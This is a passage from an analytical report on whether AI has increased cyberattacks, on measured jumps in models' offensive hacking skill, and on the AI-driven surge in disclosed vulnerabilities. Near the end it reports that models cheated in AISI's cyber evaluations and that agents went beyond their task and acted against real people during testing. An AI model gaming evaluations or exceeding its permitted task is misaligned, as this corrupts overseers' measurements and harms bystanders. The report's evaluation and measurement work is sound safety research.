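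Insurers have better information about how many potential victims there are, because they know how many policies they have sold. If 50,000 insured companies make 600 claims one year and 60,000 make 660 the next, claims have risen by 10%, but the rate has fallen from 1.2% to 1.1%. Claim rates are still hard to link to AI, because they can also change when insurers require better security or raise the minimum loss they cover. Insured companies also differ from those without insurance. Large claims can take years to settle, so a recent fall may only mean that some costs haven't been recorded yet.

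### How totals can hide real uplift

Even a perfect count of attacks might not reveal a substantial effect. Suppose a country averages 500 attacks a month, 50 of them by gangs that then start using AI. If AI lets those gangs carry out twice as many, the total rises to 550, an increase of only 10%.

Whether anyone would notice depends on how much the number of attacks normally varies. Suppose its standard deviation is 80, so that about two-thirds of months fall between 420 and 580. A month with 550 attacks would then be unremarkable, and analysts would have to average many months. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual standard of significance, they would need

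((1.96 + 0.84) × 80 / 50)² ≈ 20 months.

In this formula, 1.96 sets the significance level, 0.84 sets the power at 80%, and 50 is the increase to be detected. The time needed falls with the square of the increase, so an increase twice as large can be detected in a quarter of the time.

| Rise in monthly attacks | Extra attacks per month | Months needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 80 |
| 10% | 50 | 20 |
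| 20% | 100 | 5 |
| 50% | 250 | 1 |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that analysts know exactly what the average would have been without AI and that nothing else would have changed it. If analysts had to estimate the old average from earlier months, detecting a 10% rise would take 40 months of data from before AI and 40 from after. The wait would also be longer if busy months tended to follow busy months. With a known average and a correlation of 0.3 between consecutive months, it would be about 37 months instead of 20.

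Other causes would almost certainly interfere during such a long wait. A police raid on a large gang could cancel out AI's effect, and a war or a serious flaw in popular software could make AI look responsible for a rise it didn't cause. Collecting more data reduces the effect of random variation but doesn't remove these influences.

Totals are therefore poor at detecting moderate uplift but could be quite good at detecting a sudden jump. If attacks rose by 50%, one month of data would probably be enough to show a change, though not that AI caused it. The figures would also have to be published promptly. Verizon's May 2026 report covered data only through October 2025. If its next report follows the same schedule, a jump that began in November 2025 would first appear there in May 2027, 18 months later.

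A comparison group would make it easier to identify the cause. If cloned-voice fraud rose by 40% and forged paper invoice fraud rose by 10% in the same companies, the difference of 30 percentage points would be better evidence of AI's effect than either figure alone. Even then, criminals may have switched from one kind of fraud to the other, in which case AI would have changed the type of fraud more than the amount.

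### Scale, character and harm

Estimates of how much cybercrime involves AI differ by a factor of more than 200. Miessler's 80 entries for 2025 equal about 0.4% of the number of breaches Verizon collected for nearly the same period. IBM's figure is 25% of malicious breaches, and the withdrawn paper's was 81% of ransomware attacks. Miessler's count is far too low because most attacks are never publicly reported, and the ransomware figure has no sound basis. None of these figures measures how many attacks would not have happened without AI.

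The totals put only loose limits on that number. If AI had doubled attacks on British organisations by August 2025, the NCSC would probably have received many more calls for help. All the series described here are compatible with a 10% increase or with no increase. Attackers' growing speed is better evidence of a change in scale, because it doesn't depend on how many attacks investigators find. However, AI's share of that change is also unknown.

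The evidence about the character of attacks is stronger because different kinds of records agree. The ledger shows AI doing more of the work, and Verizon's data suggest that most of this work uses known techniques. The typical piece of AI-assisted malware used a technique with at least 55 earlier examples, and less than 2.5% of such malware used techniques with one known example or none. Guru and Klein were among Verizon's research partners, so Verizon's findings may overlap with those from their study of Anthropic's banned accounts. Sophos (2026), a security company with more than 625,000 customers, also found that AI was speeding up attacks but had not so far led to new kinds.

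Harm is the hardest to judge. The ledger gives a failed phone call the same weight as the theft of millions of records, so its growth can't show that victims lost more. In the totals for all attacks, the numbers of published ransomware victims and serious British incidents rose, while the typical ransom payment fell. AI has certainly contributed to some large losses, but these series don't show whether total losses would have been noticeably smaller without it.

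AI did attack work in six times as many ledger entries in 2026 as in 2025. Verizon's data end in October 2025 and CrowdStrike's in December 2025, so neither can show whether the spread of agents in 2026 increased attacks overall. In November 2026, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of "an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents" in the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers were finding many more flaws, but that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more of them.

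Nationally significant incidents rose by 115 in the year to August 2025, so an unprecedented rise in that category would have to be larger. An extra 115 incidents a year is nearly ten a month, compared with an average of 17 a month in 2024–25. If incidents were unrelated, two months of data would usually be enough to detect an increase of that size. But the NCSC reports these totals in an annual review, so the public could wait up to a year to learn of it.

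## Claude Mythos Preview: did hacking skill jump ahead of its trend?

A jump can take more than a year to show up in attack totals, but testers can look for a jump in capability as soon as a model exists. The best-known candidate for such a jump is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and decided not to release to the public.

### Anthropic's claim and its critics

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described a model that could surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Within a few weeks, the model had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching it. Anthropic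 said the model had found nearly all of these flaws without human steering, and called its skills "a leap".

Anthropic expected similar capabilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would misuse them, so it first gave the model to organisations that maintain important software. They could then fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. This effort, Project Glasswing, began with 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. It wanted better safeguards before releasing models of this class more widely. In October, it moved the project's members into an expanded programme for vetted security professionals.

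Critics suspected that Mythos's hacking abilities had been exaggerated. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, noted that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, and that GPT-5.5 was generally available. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and reported that other critics also cited the lack of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's launch.

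The lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence about capability, because the public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards and attackers had only been able to use it for weeks. Anthropic warned about such skills reaching people who would not use them safely, and a release with safeguards barely tests that warning. The launch does count against the idea that publicly releasing a model this capable would lead to disaster within weeks.

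The comparison between the two models is a better objection, because it suggests that Anthropic's lead was small. But it doesn't rule out a jump, since both companies could be ahead of the earlier trend.

### What AISI measured

In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

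Such tasks test one skill at a time, so AISI also used a cyber range, a simulated network on which a model has to carry out a whole attack. In this range, called "The Last Ones", the attack takes 32 steps and ends with control of a small company's network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

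The model failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once given access. The ranges had no active defenders and lacked common defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended organisation.

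The tests may also have understated the model's ability, because AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and performance was still improving at that limit. A patient attacker could use more tokens. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a 100-million-token attempt with Opus 4.6 cost only about $85.

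### Thirty-two steps in a row

Being the first to finish need not mean a model's skill jumped, because gradual progress can look sudden if only finished attempts count, as with RAND's attack chains. Suppose a model passes each step with probability *p*, and one failure ends the attempt. It then finishes all 32 steps with probability *p*³² and completes *p*(1 − *p*³²)/(1 − *p*) steps on average.

| Chance of passing each step | Chance of finishing | Average steps completed |
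|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 9 |
| 95% | 19% | 15 |
| 99% | 72% | 27 |

Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% cuts the failure rate to a tenth of what it was. That is a substantial improvement, but it could happen without any sudden change in skill.

The same arithmetic shows why the lack of defenders matters. If each step had a 5% chance of alerting someone who then stopped the attack, only 19% of attacks would get through 32 steps unnoticed. A model that finished 30% of the time on an undefended network would then finish about 6% of the time.

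Finishing 3 attempts in 10 corresponds to *p* ≈ 0.963. At that value, the formula predicts an average of about 18 steps per attempt, but the model averaged 22. Its seven unfinished attempts must have averaged nearly 18 steps, while the formula predicts about 12 for those attempts.

Some of this gap could be luck, because the standard error of an average over ten such attempts is nearly 4 steps. But later models also did better than predicted. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 finished once in ten attempts and averaged 17 steps, compared with a prediction of 12. The most capable American models finished 6 and 7 times in ten and averaged 28.5 steps, compared with a prediction of about 26.

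The most likely explanation is that some steps are much harder than others. Suppose a model always passes the first 18 steps, passes the nineteenth 30% of the time, and always passes the rest. It would complete every step in 3 of 10 attempts and average 22 steps, just as Mythos Preview did. The difficulty in the real range surely isn't all in one step, but AISI did see models stall. For example, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then got stuck. AISI couldn't tell whether such models lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

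If one or two obstacles cause most failures, a model's first finished attempt mainly shows that it has learned to get past them. The jump looks smaller when measured by steps completed. By AISI's figures, Claude Opus 4.5 reached about step 11 in November 2025, Opus 4.6 reached step 16 in February 2026, and Mythos Preview reached step 22 in April. At the earlier rate of five steps in three months, the last six steps would have taken 3.6 months instead of two, so Mythos Preview was less than two months ahead. Two earlier models are weak evidence of a trend, and steps differ in difficulty, but the size of a jump clearly depends a lot on how testers score it.

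### Two versions of one model

People disagreed about GPT-5.5 partly because they were comparing it with different versions of Mythos Preview. AISI's April results came from an early checkpoint, a version saved during development. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer one. That version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10, the same as the early version.

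Epoch AI identifies the stronger version as the one Anthropic gave to Project Glasswing's members. Sceptics who called the two models equal were therefore roughly right about the early version but wrong about the one Anthropic was restricting. A public model matched the original 3 in 10 within weeks, so that score did not prove that only Anthropic had a model this capable.

Ten attempts per model are also too few to separate the models well. The 95% interval for the success rate is about 7% to 65% for a model that finishes 3 of 10 attempts, and 26% to 88% for one that finishes 6. The Cooling Tower results add useful evidence because every other model scored zero there.

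Saturated tests added to the confusion. A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. For example, AISI had six tasks that would take an expert at least eight hours. The newer Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a tight token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. These tasks could therefore show almost none of the difference between the models, however large it was.

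Saturation can also make a lead look more meaningful than it is. Anthropic's announcement cited CyberGym results as evidence of a substantial improvement over Opus 4.6. In this test, models have to crash a program by using a flaw described to them. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated. The best models cause a crash more than 95% of the time if any flaw counts, so scores may differ partly because some models didn't understand that they had to use the described one.

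### Seven months ahead of trend

To reduce its dependence on any one test, Epoch AI combined about fifteen of them into an index called the Cyber-ECI. Most of the tests measure how well models develop exploits. An index like this estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test from whatever scores are available, so it can compare models that took different tests. In a simple version, the expected score is

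1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)).

Newer, harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym showed a gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 that older tests did not show, because strong models all score close to 100% on a test that is too easy for them. For example, if one model's ability is 3 points above a test's difficulty and another's is 5 points above it, they would score 95% and 99%. On a test that is 4 points harder, the same models would score 27% and 73%.

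Epoch AI compared the models with a straight-line trend since early 2025. The stronger version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Both intervals exclude zero, so both models were probably ahead of trend. The intervals overlap slightly, and the one for Mythos Preview is wide enough that its lead could be modest or about a year.

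All-or-nothing scoring can't explain the whole lead, because Mythos Preview made one of its biggest gains on ExploitBench, which gives credit for each of 16 stages towards a full exploit. Its results on AISI's ranges also contributed to the lead, so the index and AISI's tests are not independent evidence.

The trend covered only about 15 months, and the seven-month lead is nearly half of that. The lead also depends on when Anthropic chose to disclose the model. It announced Mythos Preview before it had the safeguards it wanted for a general release. If it had announced the same model three months later, the lead would have been about four months.

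The index provides little evidence about finding vulnerabilities, the other skill Anthropic had emphasised, and Epoch AI found no unsaturated test of that skill. Published flaws surged after April, but Project Glasswing also funded much more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

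The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, got one minor vulnerability and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI was already very good at finding flaws. But curl may also be a poor test of whether Mythos Preview is better, because even a perfect tool would find few flaws once most had been found with other tools and fixed.

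Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large improvement in developing exploits. Its advantage in finding flaws probably came more from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. That could still matter a lot, because people would need much less time to check its reports.

### Doubling times

Researchers also measure progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to do it. AISI estimated, for instance, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

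The speed of progress depends heavily on the period. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety group, found the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024. AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, which raises the implied growth per year from 2.8-fold to almost sixfold.

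This choice can create or remove a jump. Suppose a new model has four times the horizon of the best model from three months earlier, which is two doublings. The formula for a lead in months then gives very different answers:

| Earlier doubling time | Time the gain would have taken | Months ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 months (Lyptus, since 2019) | 19.6 months | 16.6 |
| 5.7 months (Lyptus, since 2024) | 11.4 months | 8.4 |
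| 4.7 months (AISI, since late 2024) | 9.4 months | 6.4 |

A trend that starts in 2019 mixes slow early progress with much faster recent progress, so nearly any new model will look like a jump. Starting the trend in late 2024 makes the comparison fairer, but the trend is then based on fewer models. AISI checked whether this was a problem by leaving out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

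Combining different studies is even riskier. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, July 2025) estimated a doubling time of about five months and found that the best models had a 50% chance of completing a six-minute task. Lyptus put the equivalent figure at about three hours for Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. Combining the two results would imply a doubling every six weeks, but the difference is probably due to the studies' different tasks and methods.

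The measured horizon also depends on how much computing testers allow. AISI normally capped each task at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable. Its *More compute, more capability* found that a cap of 50 million raised the horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained the most from the larger budget, which made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper. A change of that size would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9.

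Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well ahead of both of AISI's trends, but AISI couldn't say by how much, because its longest task would take an expert 12 hours and the models solved nearly all the long ones. In May it wrote that the results might be an isolated break or part of a faster trend. It also looked at software tasks timed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The length of task that models could complete doubled every 4.2 months without Mythos Preview in the data and every 4 months with it, so the model changed that broader trend only slightly.

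### The models that followed

Later models help show which explanation is right. In April, Mythos Preview reached a level that Epoch AI's trend would have reached in about November. If it was only an early arrival, the best models should have stayed near its level until November. If it was a one-time jump followed by progress at the old rate, later models should have stayed about seven months ahead of the trend. If it was the start of a lasting speed-up, that lead should have grown.

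At first, it seemed plausible that Mythos Preview's hacking skill was ahead of the trend. It succeeded in 29.2% of attempts on CyScenarioBench, the security company Irregular's test of complete multi-stage attacks. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June, raised that only to 36.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27%.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* then reported a score of 59%. AISI was publishing other tests of this model by 28 September, so the best score had doubled in less than six months. A model that completes twice the share of attacks isn't necessarily twice as skilled, but such a fast rise is hard to reconcile with a model that had merely arrived seven months early.

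Irregular also tested the models on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any in the "Elite" category, and GPT-6 Astra did not succeed in attacking fully hardened targets. Its success rate on evasion tasks was 52%, almost unchanged from GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. The skills that matter most against alert defenders may therefore be improving more slowly than those needed on an undefended range.

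AISI built harder ranges after The Last Ones became too easy. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on AISI's most difficult range, the hardened network with no planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed attempt, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, succeeded 12 times out of 12. Its fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

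A record of 12 out of 12 makes it very likely that the true success rate in this test was above 75%. But AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The range also has too short a history to show how many months of progress separate the models, and counting only finished attempts may exaggerate the difference. The NCSC, Britain's cybersecurity agency, was less cautious in titling its 2026 publication *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

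The record has other weaknesses. In July AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If testers miss some of the cheating, an increase in cheating can look like an increase in skill. In August AISI disclosed that agents had gone beyond their task during testing and acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and could resume most work only around the start of October. The pause interrupted testing in the months when knowing the pace of progress would have been most useful.

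Even so, noise is now the least likely explanation for the April result. Two companies' models were ahead of trend on a broad index, and AISI called their gains some of the largest it had seen since it began testing in 2023. It is also unlikely that Mythos Preview was just an early arrival on the old trend, because GPT-6 Astra clearly surpassed it before that trend would have reached its level.

Whether this was a one-time jump or a speed-up is harder to judge, but the evidence fits a speed-up better. AISI's estimated doubling time had already shortened before April. In March, AISI noted that success on Irregular's hard tasks had risen from near zero to roughly 60%. GPT-6 Astra then brought another large gain within six months. That nearly meets the standard used by AI Impacts, which waited for a second jump in a row before accepting a faster trend. Mythos Preview was probably a large step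 within a period of faster progress, though no single unsaturated test covers that whole period. Extending Epoch AI's index with the same method would give a clearer answer. If GPT-6.2 Astra were about seven months ahead of the old trend in November, the April result would look like a one-time jump. A lead of twelve months or more would be strong evidence of a speed-up.

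## The rise in disclosed vulnerabilities and how many are exploited

The number of newly published vulnerabilities has jumped since Mythos Preview appeared. Epoch AI counts CVEs of high or critical severity (at least 7 out of 10) from 21 notable organisations, such as Microsoft, Google and Linux. Before April 2026, these organisations had never published more than about 490 in a month. They published about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July.

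Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) gives totals for later months across all organisations that issue CVEs. The 21 organisations accounted for a little under half of the severe CVEs in July.

| Month | High and critical CVEs, all issuers | All CVEs |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 average | 1,634 | 3,983 |
| June 2026 | 4,125 | 7,815 |
| July 2026 | 5,421 | 9,756 |
| August 2026 | 7,045 | 12,252 |
| September 2026 | 7,748 | 14,922 |
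| October 2026 | 8,492 | 17,001 |
| November 2026 | 7,995 | 17,223 |

This was a jump relative to any reasonable trend. High and critical CVEs grew by about 12% between 2024 and 2025. At that rate, they would have taken nearly 15 years to reach the level of October and November 2026. Even at 25% a year, the rate at which all CVEs grew between 2022 and 2025, reaching that level would have taken about seven years.

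The number of CVEs depends partly on what issuers choose to publish, so it is not a count of the flaws people have found, let alone of all the flaws in the world's software. For example, Linux began issuing its own CVEs in February 2024 and soon added thousands for old bug fixes. The CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July 2026* (2026) records that participants described duplicate reports, false alarms and flaws that AI had made up, so some of the new CVEs may not describe real flaws.

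Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* criticized analysts for announcing a spike in CVEs based on a group of issuers they had picked themselves. It found that only 24 of the 100 most prolific issuers had recently sped up, and that overall growth had already accelerated in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The criticism was fair for the early figures, but selective counting can't explain the totals for all issuers, which had quadrupled by autumn.

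### Better models or bigger budgets

The timing suggests that AI was responsible, but the rise may have started too early for Mythos Preview to be the only cause. Poleg's *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors* found that the count for 20 large vendors was already climbing in February. Anthropic's partners had used the model for several weeks before the April announcement, which could explain a rise in March but probably not one in February. Earlier AI models may have started the increase.

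The best evidence on the cause of the rise comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), which compared 13 members of Project Glasswing with Chinese technology firms that Anthropic's terms barred from using any of its models. The paper measures how much the number of flaws grew in each group. For example, if the monthly number rose from 100 to 300 at firms with access and from 100 to 120 at firms without it, the method would attribute a 2.5-fold increase (300/120) to access.

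Mosk found that access more than doubled disclosures and increased disclosures of high-impact flaws by about 150%. Chinese law restricts what firms may disclose. This would distort the comparison only if the restrictions had changed, and Mosk found no sign that they had.

The study also tracked independent researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws in other companies' software. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many elsewhere. Glasswing may therefore have indirectly caused some of the increase at other companies.

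This is strong evidence that the programme increased disclosures, but members got the usage credits, worth up to $100 million, as well as a better model. The publicity also gave companies another reason to search. The Chinese firms got neither the model nor the credits, so comparing the two groups can't separate the effect of the model's capability from the effect of the money spent on using it.

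The $100 million in credits was large enough to have contributed noticeably to the rise. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that finding a flaw worth acting on still costs a few thousand dollars. At $3,000 each, $100 million would pay for about 33,000. Between April and November, issuers published about 33,600 more high and critical CVEs than they would have at the 2025 rate. The close match is a coincidence, because members may not have used all the credits, many flaws are less severe than that, and other companies paid for their own searches.

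The effects of model skill and spending also multiply. If a better model halves the cost of finding a flaw and companies spend five times as much, they find ten times as many flaws. The better model alone would have doubled the number, and the extra spending alone would have raised it fivefold, so there is no single correct way to divide the increase between the two.

A fair test of skill would give an older model the same budget and the same code. Nobody has published a large test of this kind, but two smaller comparisons suggest that older or weaker models would have found many flaws. One is AISLE's report that small open models could recognise some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Searching a whole program is harder because the model can raise false alarms on all the sound code. Suppose a program has 10,000 blocks of code and one serious flaw. A model that always recognises the flaw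 but wrongly flags 5% of the sound blocks would raise about 500 false alarms. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1%, it would raise about ten, which a person could check in a day or two.

The other comparison is curl, where Mythos Preview found only one low-severity flaw. Epoch AI notes that several AI scanners had reportedly already searched its code. If those earlier tools had found nearly all of curl's flaws, they might have done the same for other software if someone had paid to run them. But few projects get as much attention as curl, so its result may be weak evidence about neglected code.

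Epoch AI concluded that it was unclear how much better Mythos Preview was than older models at finding flaws on a fixed budget. Even its advantage in judging which flaws were serious may be small. Help Net Security reports that when the security company Echo analyzed 27 published flaws, only one of the eight that the model had rated critical kept that rating after review. But older models may have judged severity even less accurately.

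AI very probably caused much of the surge, because the increase was much larger where companies had access to the best model. It remains unknown how much of the increase the same companies could have achieved with older models and the same budget.

### From candidate to patch

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that follows the flaws its models find in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. On 2 November 2026 it showed:

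| Stage | Findings | Subset of |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | Candidates |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | Reviewed |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | Confirmed |
| Reported without outside review | 3,225 | Candidates |
| All reported to maintainers | 5,087 | Candidates |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | All reported |
| Patched | 629 | All reported |

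The 5,087 reported findings are not all among the 6,009 confirmed ones, because most went straight to software maintainers without an independent check. Some may be false alarms. The 629 patched findings are not all among the acknowledged ones either, because some maintainers fix a flaw without replying.

The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed. If that rate held for every candidate, about 35,800 would be real. But Echo warned that the first 1,900 findings reviewed were unlikely to be a random sample, and the firms may well have reviewed the best candidates first. If only half of the unreviewed candidates were real, the total would be about 21,800.

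Anthropic calls human review the limiting step. Thousands of confirmed findings have not reached maintainers through that review, though some may duplicate earlier reports. Patching is slower still. Only about 12% of reported findings have been fixed, up from 6% in May (97 patches for 1,596 reports). Since May, the number of candidate vulnerabilities has risen by 65%, while the number of patches has risen more than sixfold.

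Large companies may be coping better. Mosk found that vendors took no longer than before to fix reported flaws. But this finding is based on the time from when a vendor reserves a CVE number to when it publishes the flaw, so it leaves out flaws still waiting for a fix.

The findings on the dashboard also account for very little of the surge in CVEs. They had received only 230 CVE numbers, while issuers published more than 90,000 CVEs between April and November. Anthropic's partners searched their own products separately, and many other people were also looking for vulnerabilities.

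### What attackers did with the new flaws

The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps the best-known list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. It added 187 in 2023, 185 in 2024 and 245 in 2025, bringing the total to 1,484, according to heise online's *CISA catalog of attacked vulnerabilities grew by 20 percent in 2025*. By 10 May 2026 the total was 1,590, according to the dashboard *Vulnerabilities & Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026). That increase of 106 is a pace of nearly 300 a year, about 20% more than in 2025.

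In the months available since then, additions have not risen with disclosures. CISA added 30 vulnerabilities in August, according to SOCRadar's *CVE trends September 2026* (2026), but it had added 32 in March 2025, well before the surge. August's additions were about one and a half times the 2025 average, while the number of CVEs published that month was three times the 2025 average.

The security company VulnCheck keeps a longer list. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 vulnerabilities with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, up 10% on the previous six months. The number of new CVEs rose 45% over the same period, so newly exploited vulnerabilities fell from nearly 2% of new CVEs to 1.4%, continuing a decline from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023.

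Of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. This is close to the overall rate, so flaws found with AI don't seem unusually attractive to attackers. Most of these flaws are recent, however, so attackers may still exploit more of them.

The timing of exploitation changed more than its amount. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) breaks the totals down by how long after a CVE's publication the first evidence appeared. Halving the 2025 figures makes them comparable:

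| First evidence of exploitation | 2025, per half-year | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 128 | 116 |
| 1–31 days after | 40 | 75 |
| 32–365 days after | 114 | 156 |
| More than a year after | 160 | 148 |

Exploitation on or before the day of publication fell slightly, while exploitation in the following month nearly doubled. This is consistent with defenders finding more flaws first and attackers getting faster at using published ones. But attackers also had more new flaws to choose from. If exploitation in the first month had grown only as fast as the number of CVEs, it would have risen from 40 to about 58. It rose to 75, and chance could explain the difference.

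Attackers' use of zero-days is harder to track. Google counted 90 in 2025, half of them aimed at businesses, according to SecurityWeek, but that count ends before the surge. Microsoft's monthly updates give a partial picture, in which hundreds of extra patches did not come with a similar increase in zero-days. In July 2026 the company patched 622 flaws, two of which attackers had already exploited, according to Ullrich of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. *Microsoft Patch Tuesday August 2026* (Marinho, 2026) reports 418 flaws for August, one of which attackers were exploiting.

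Mosk followed the Glasswing firms' flaws for longer, up to late October. Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4% of them within a month of publication. Relative to Chinese firms' flaws, that share then fell by about two-thirds, because many more flaws were published but the number exploited did not change. Publishing so many more flaws therefore did not noticeably help attackers, but the unchanged number doesn't show that the programme prevented any attacks.

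A modest benefit from the programme, such as a one-fifth fall in exploited flaws, would have been hard to distinguish from chance. Before the launch, the Glasswing firms published about 340 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about five of these within a month. That makes around 29 exploited flaws over half a year, and chance alone could easily change that total by five or more.

### Why time to exploit seems to have collapsed

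Some widely quoted figures suggest that attackers have become much faster. Google's Mandiant put the average time to exploit at 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative figure means that exploitation began, on average, before a patch was available. Mandiant did not blame AI, and said that 2025 was not the year when breaches resulted directly from AI.

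The Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks the same interval, shows an even steeper fall. Its average dropped from 2.3 years for 2018 to −23 hours for 2026, according to *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock* (Gerlach, 2026). Both sources now give a negative average, but their figures for 2018 differ more than tenfold.

Averages like these are biased because any recent flaw that has already been exploited must have been exploited quickly. Suppose attackers exploit half of a year's flaws after 10 days and the other half after 700 days. The average is 355 days, but someone who has watched for only one year would see only the first half and calculate an average of 10 days. Even if attackers' speed never changed, the newest flaws would always appear to be exploited about 35 times faster than the old ones, and each year's average would rise as the slow cases came in.

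A chart in *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) shows that the Clock groups flaws by year of publication, which exposes it to this bias. Many slow cases are missing. VulnCheck found that 36% of the flaws newly exploited in 2025 were more than a year old, and Cisco Talos found that 39% of the flaws CISA added to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities that year had CVE numbers from 2024 or earlier.

The Clock's data include only flaws for which an exploit already exists. Using these data, Tom's Hardware reported that none of 2026's flaws remained unexploited after six weeks, compared with about 24% of 2025's. A 2026 flaw that attackers first use in 2028 isn't in the data yet, so it can't be counted as unexploited after six weeks.

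The bias can't create cases of early exploitation, but it can make the average negative by hiding late ones. Gerlach acknowledges the bias but wrongly argues that it can only pull an average towards zero, never below it. Suppose attackers exploit 40 of 100 flaws ten days before disclosure and the other 60 flaws 200 days after it. The true average is 116 days. Three months after disclosure, only the first 40 are visible, and the average is −10 days.

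The early years have the opposite problem because, as jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock* (2026) points out, almost nobody was systematically tracking exploitation in 2018. CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities began in 2021. A flaw that attackers used for a week in 2018 and then abandoned could easily have escaped later lists, while one still in use in 2022 would have been listed, possibly with its first exploitation dated years too late. Older flaws therefore look slower to exploit than newer ones, even if attackers have not become any faster.

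The same critique found that the Clock sometimes measures the time until an attack and sometimes the time until an exploit is available, and that CVE records often lack the true date of disclosure. For 2024 the Clock counted 320 zero-days, compared with 89 in VulnDB, a commercial database. The critic works on VulnDB and so has an interest in its reputation, but a gap that large shows how much the count of zero-days depends on the dates used.

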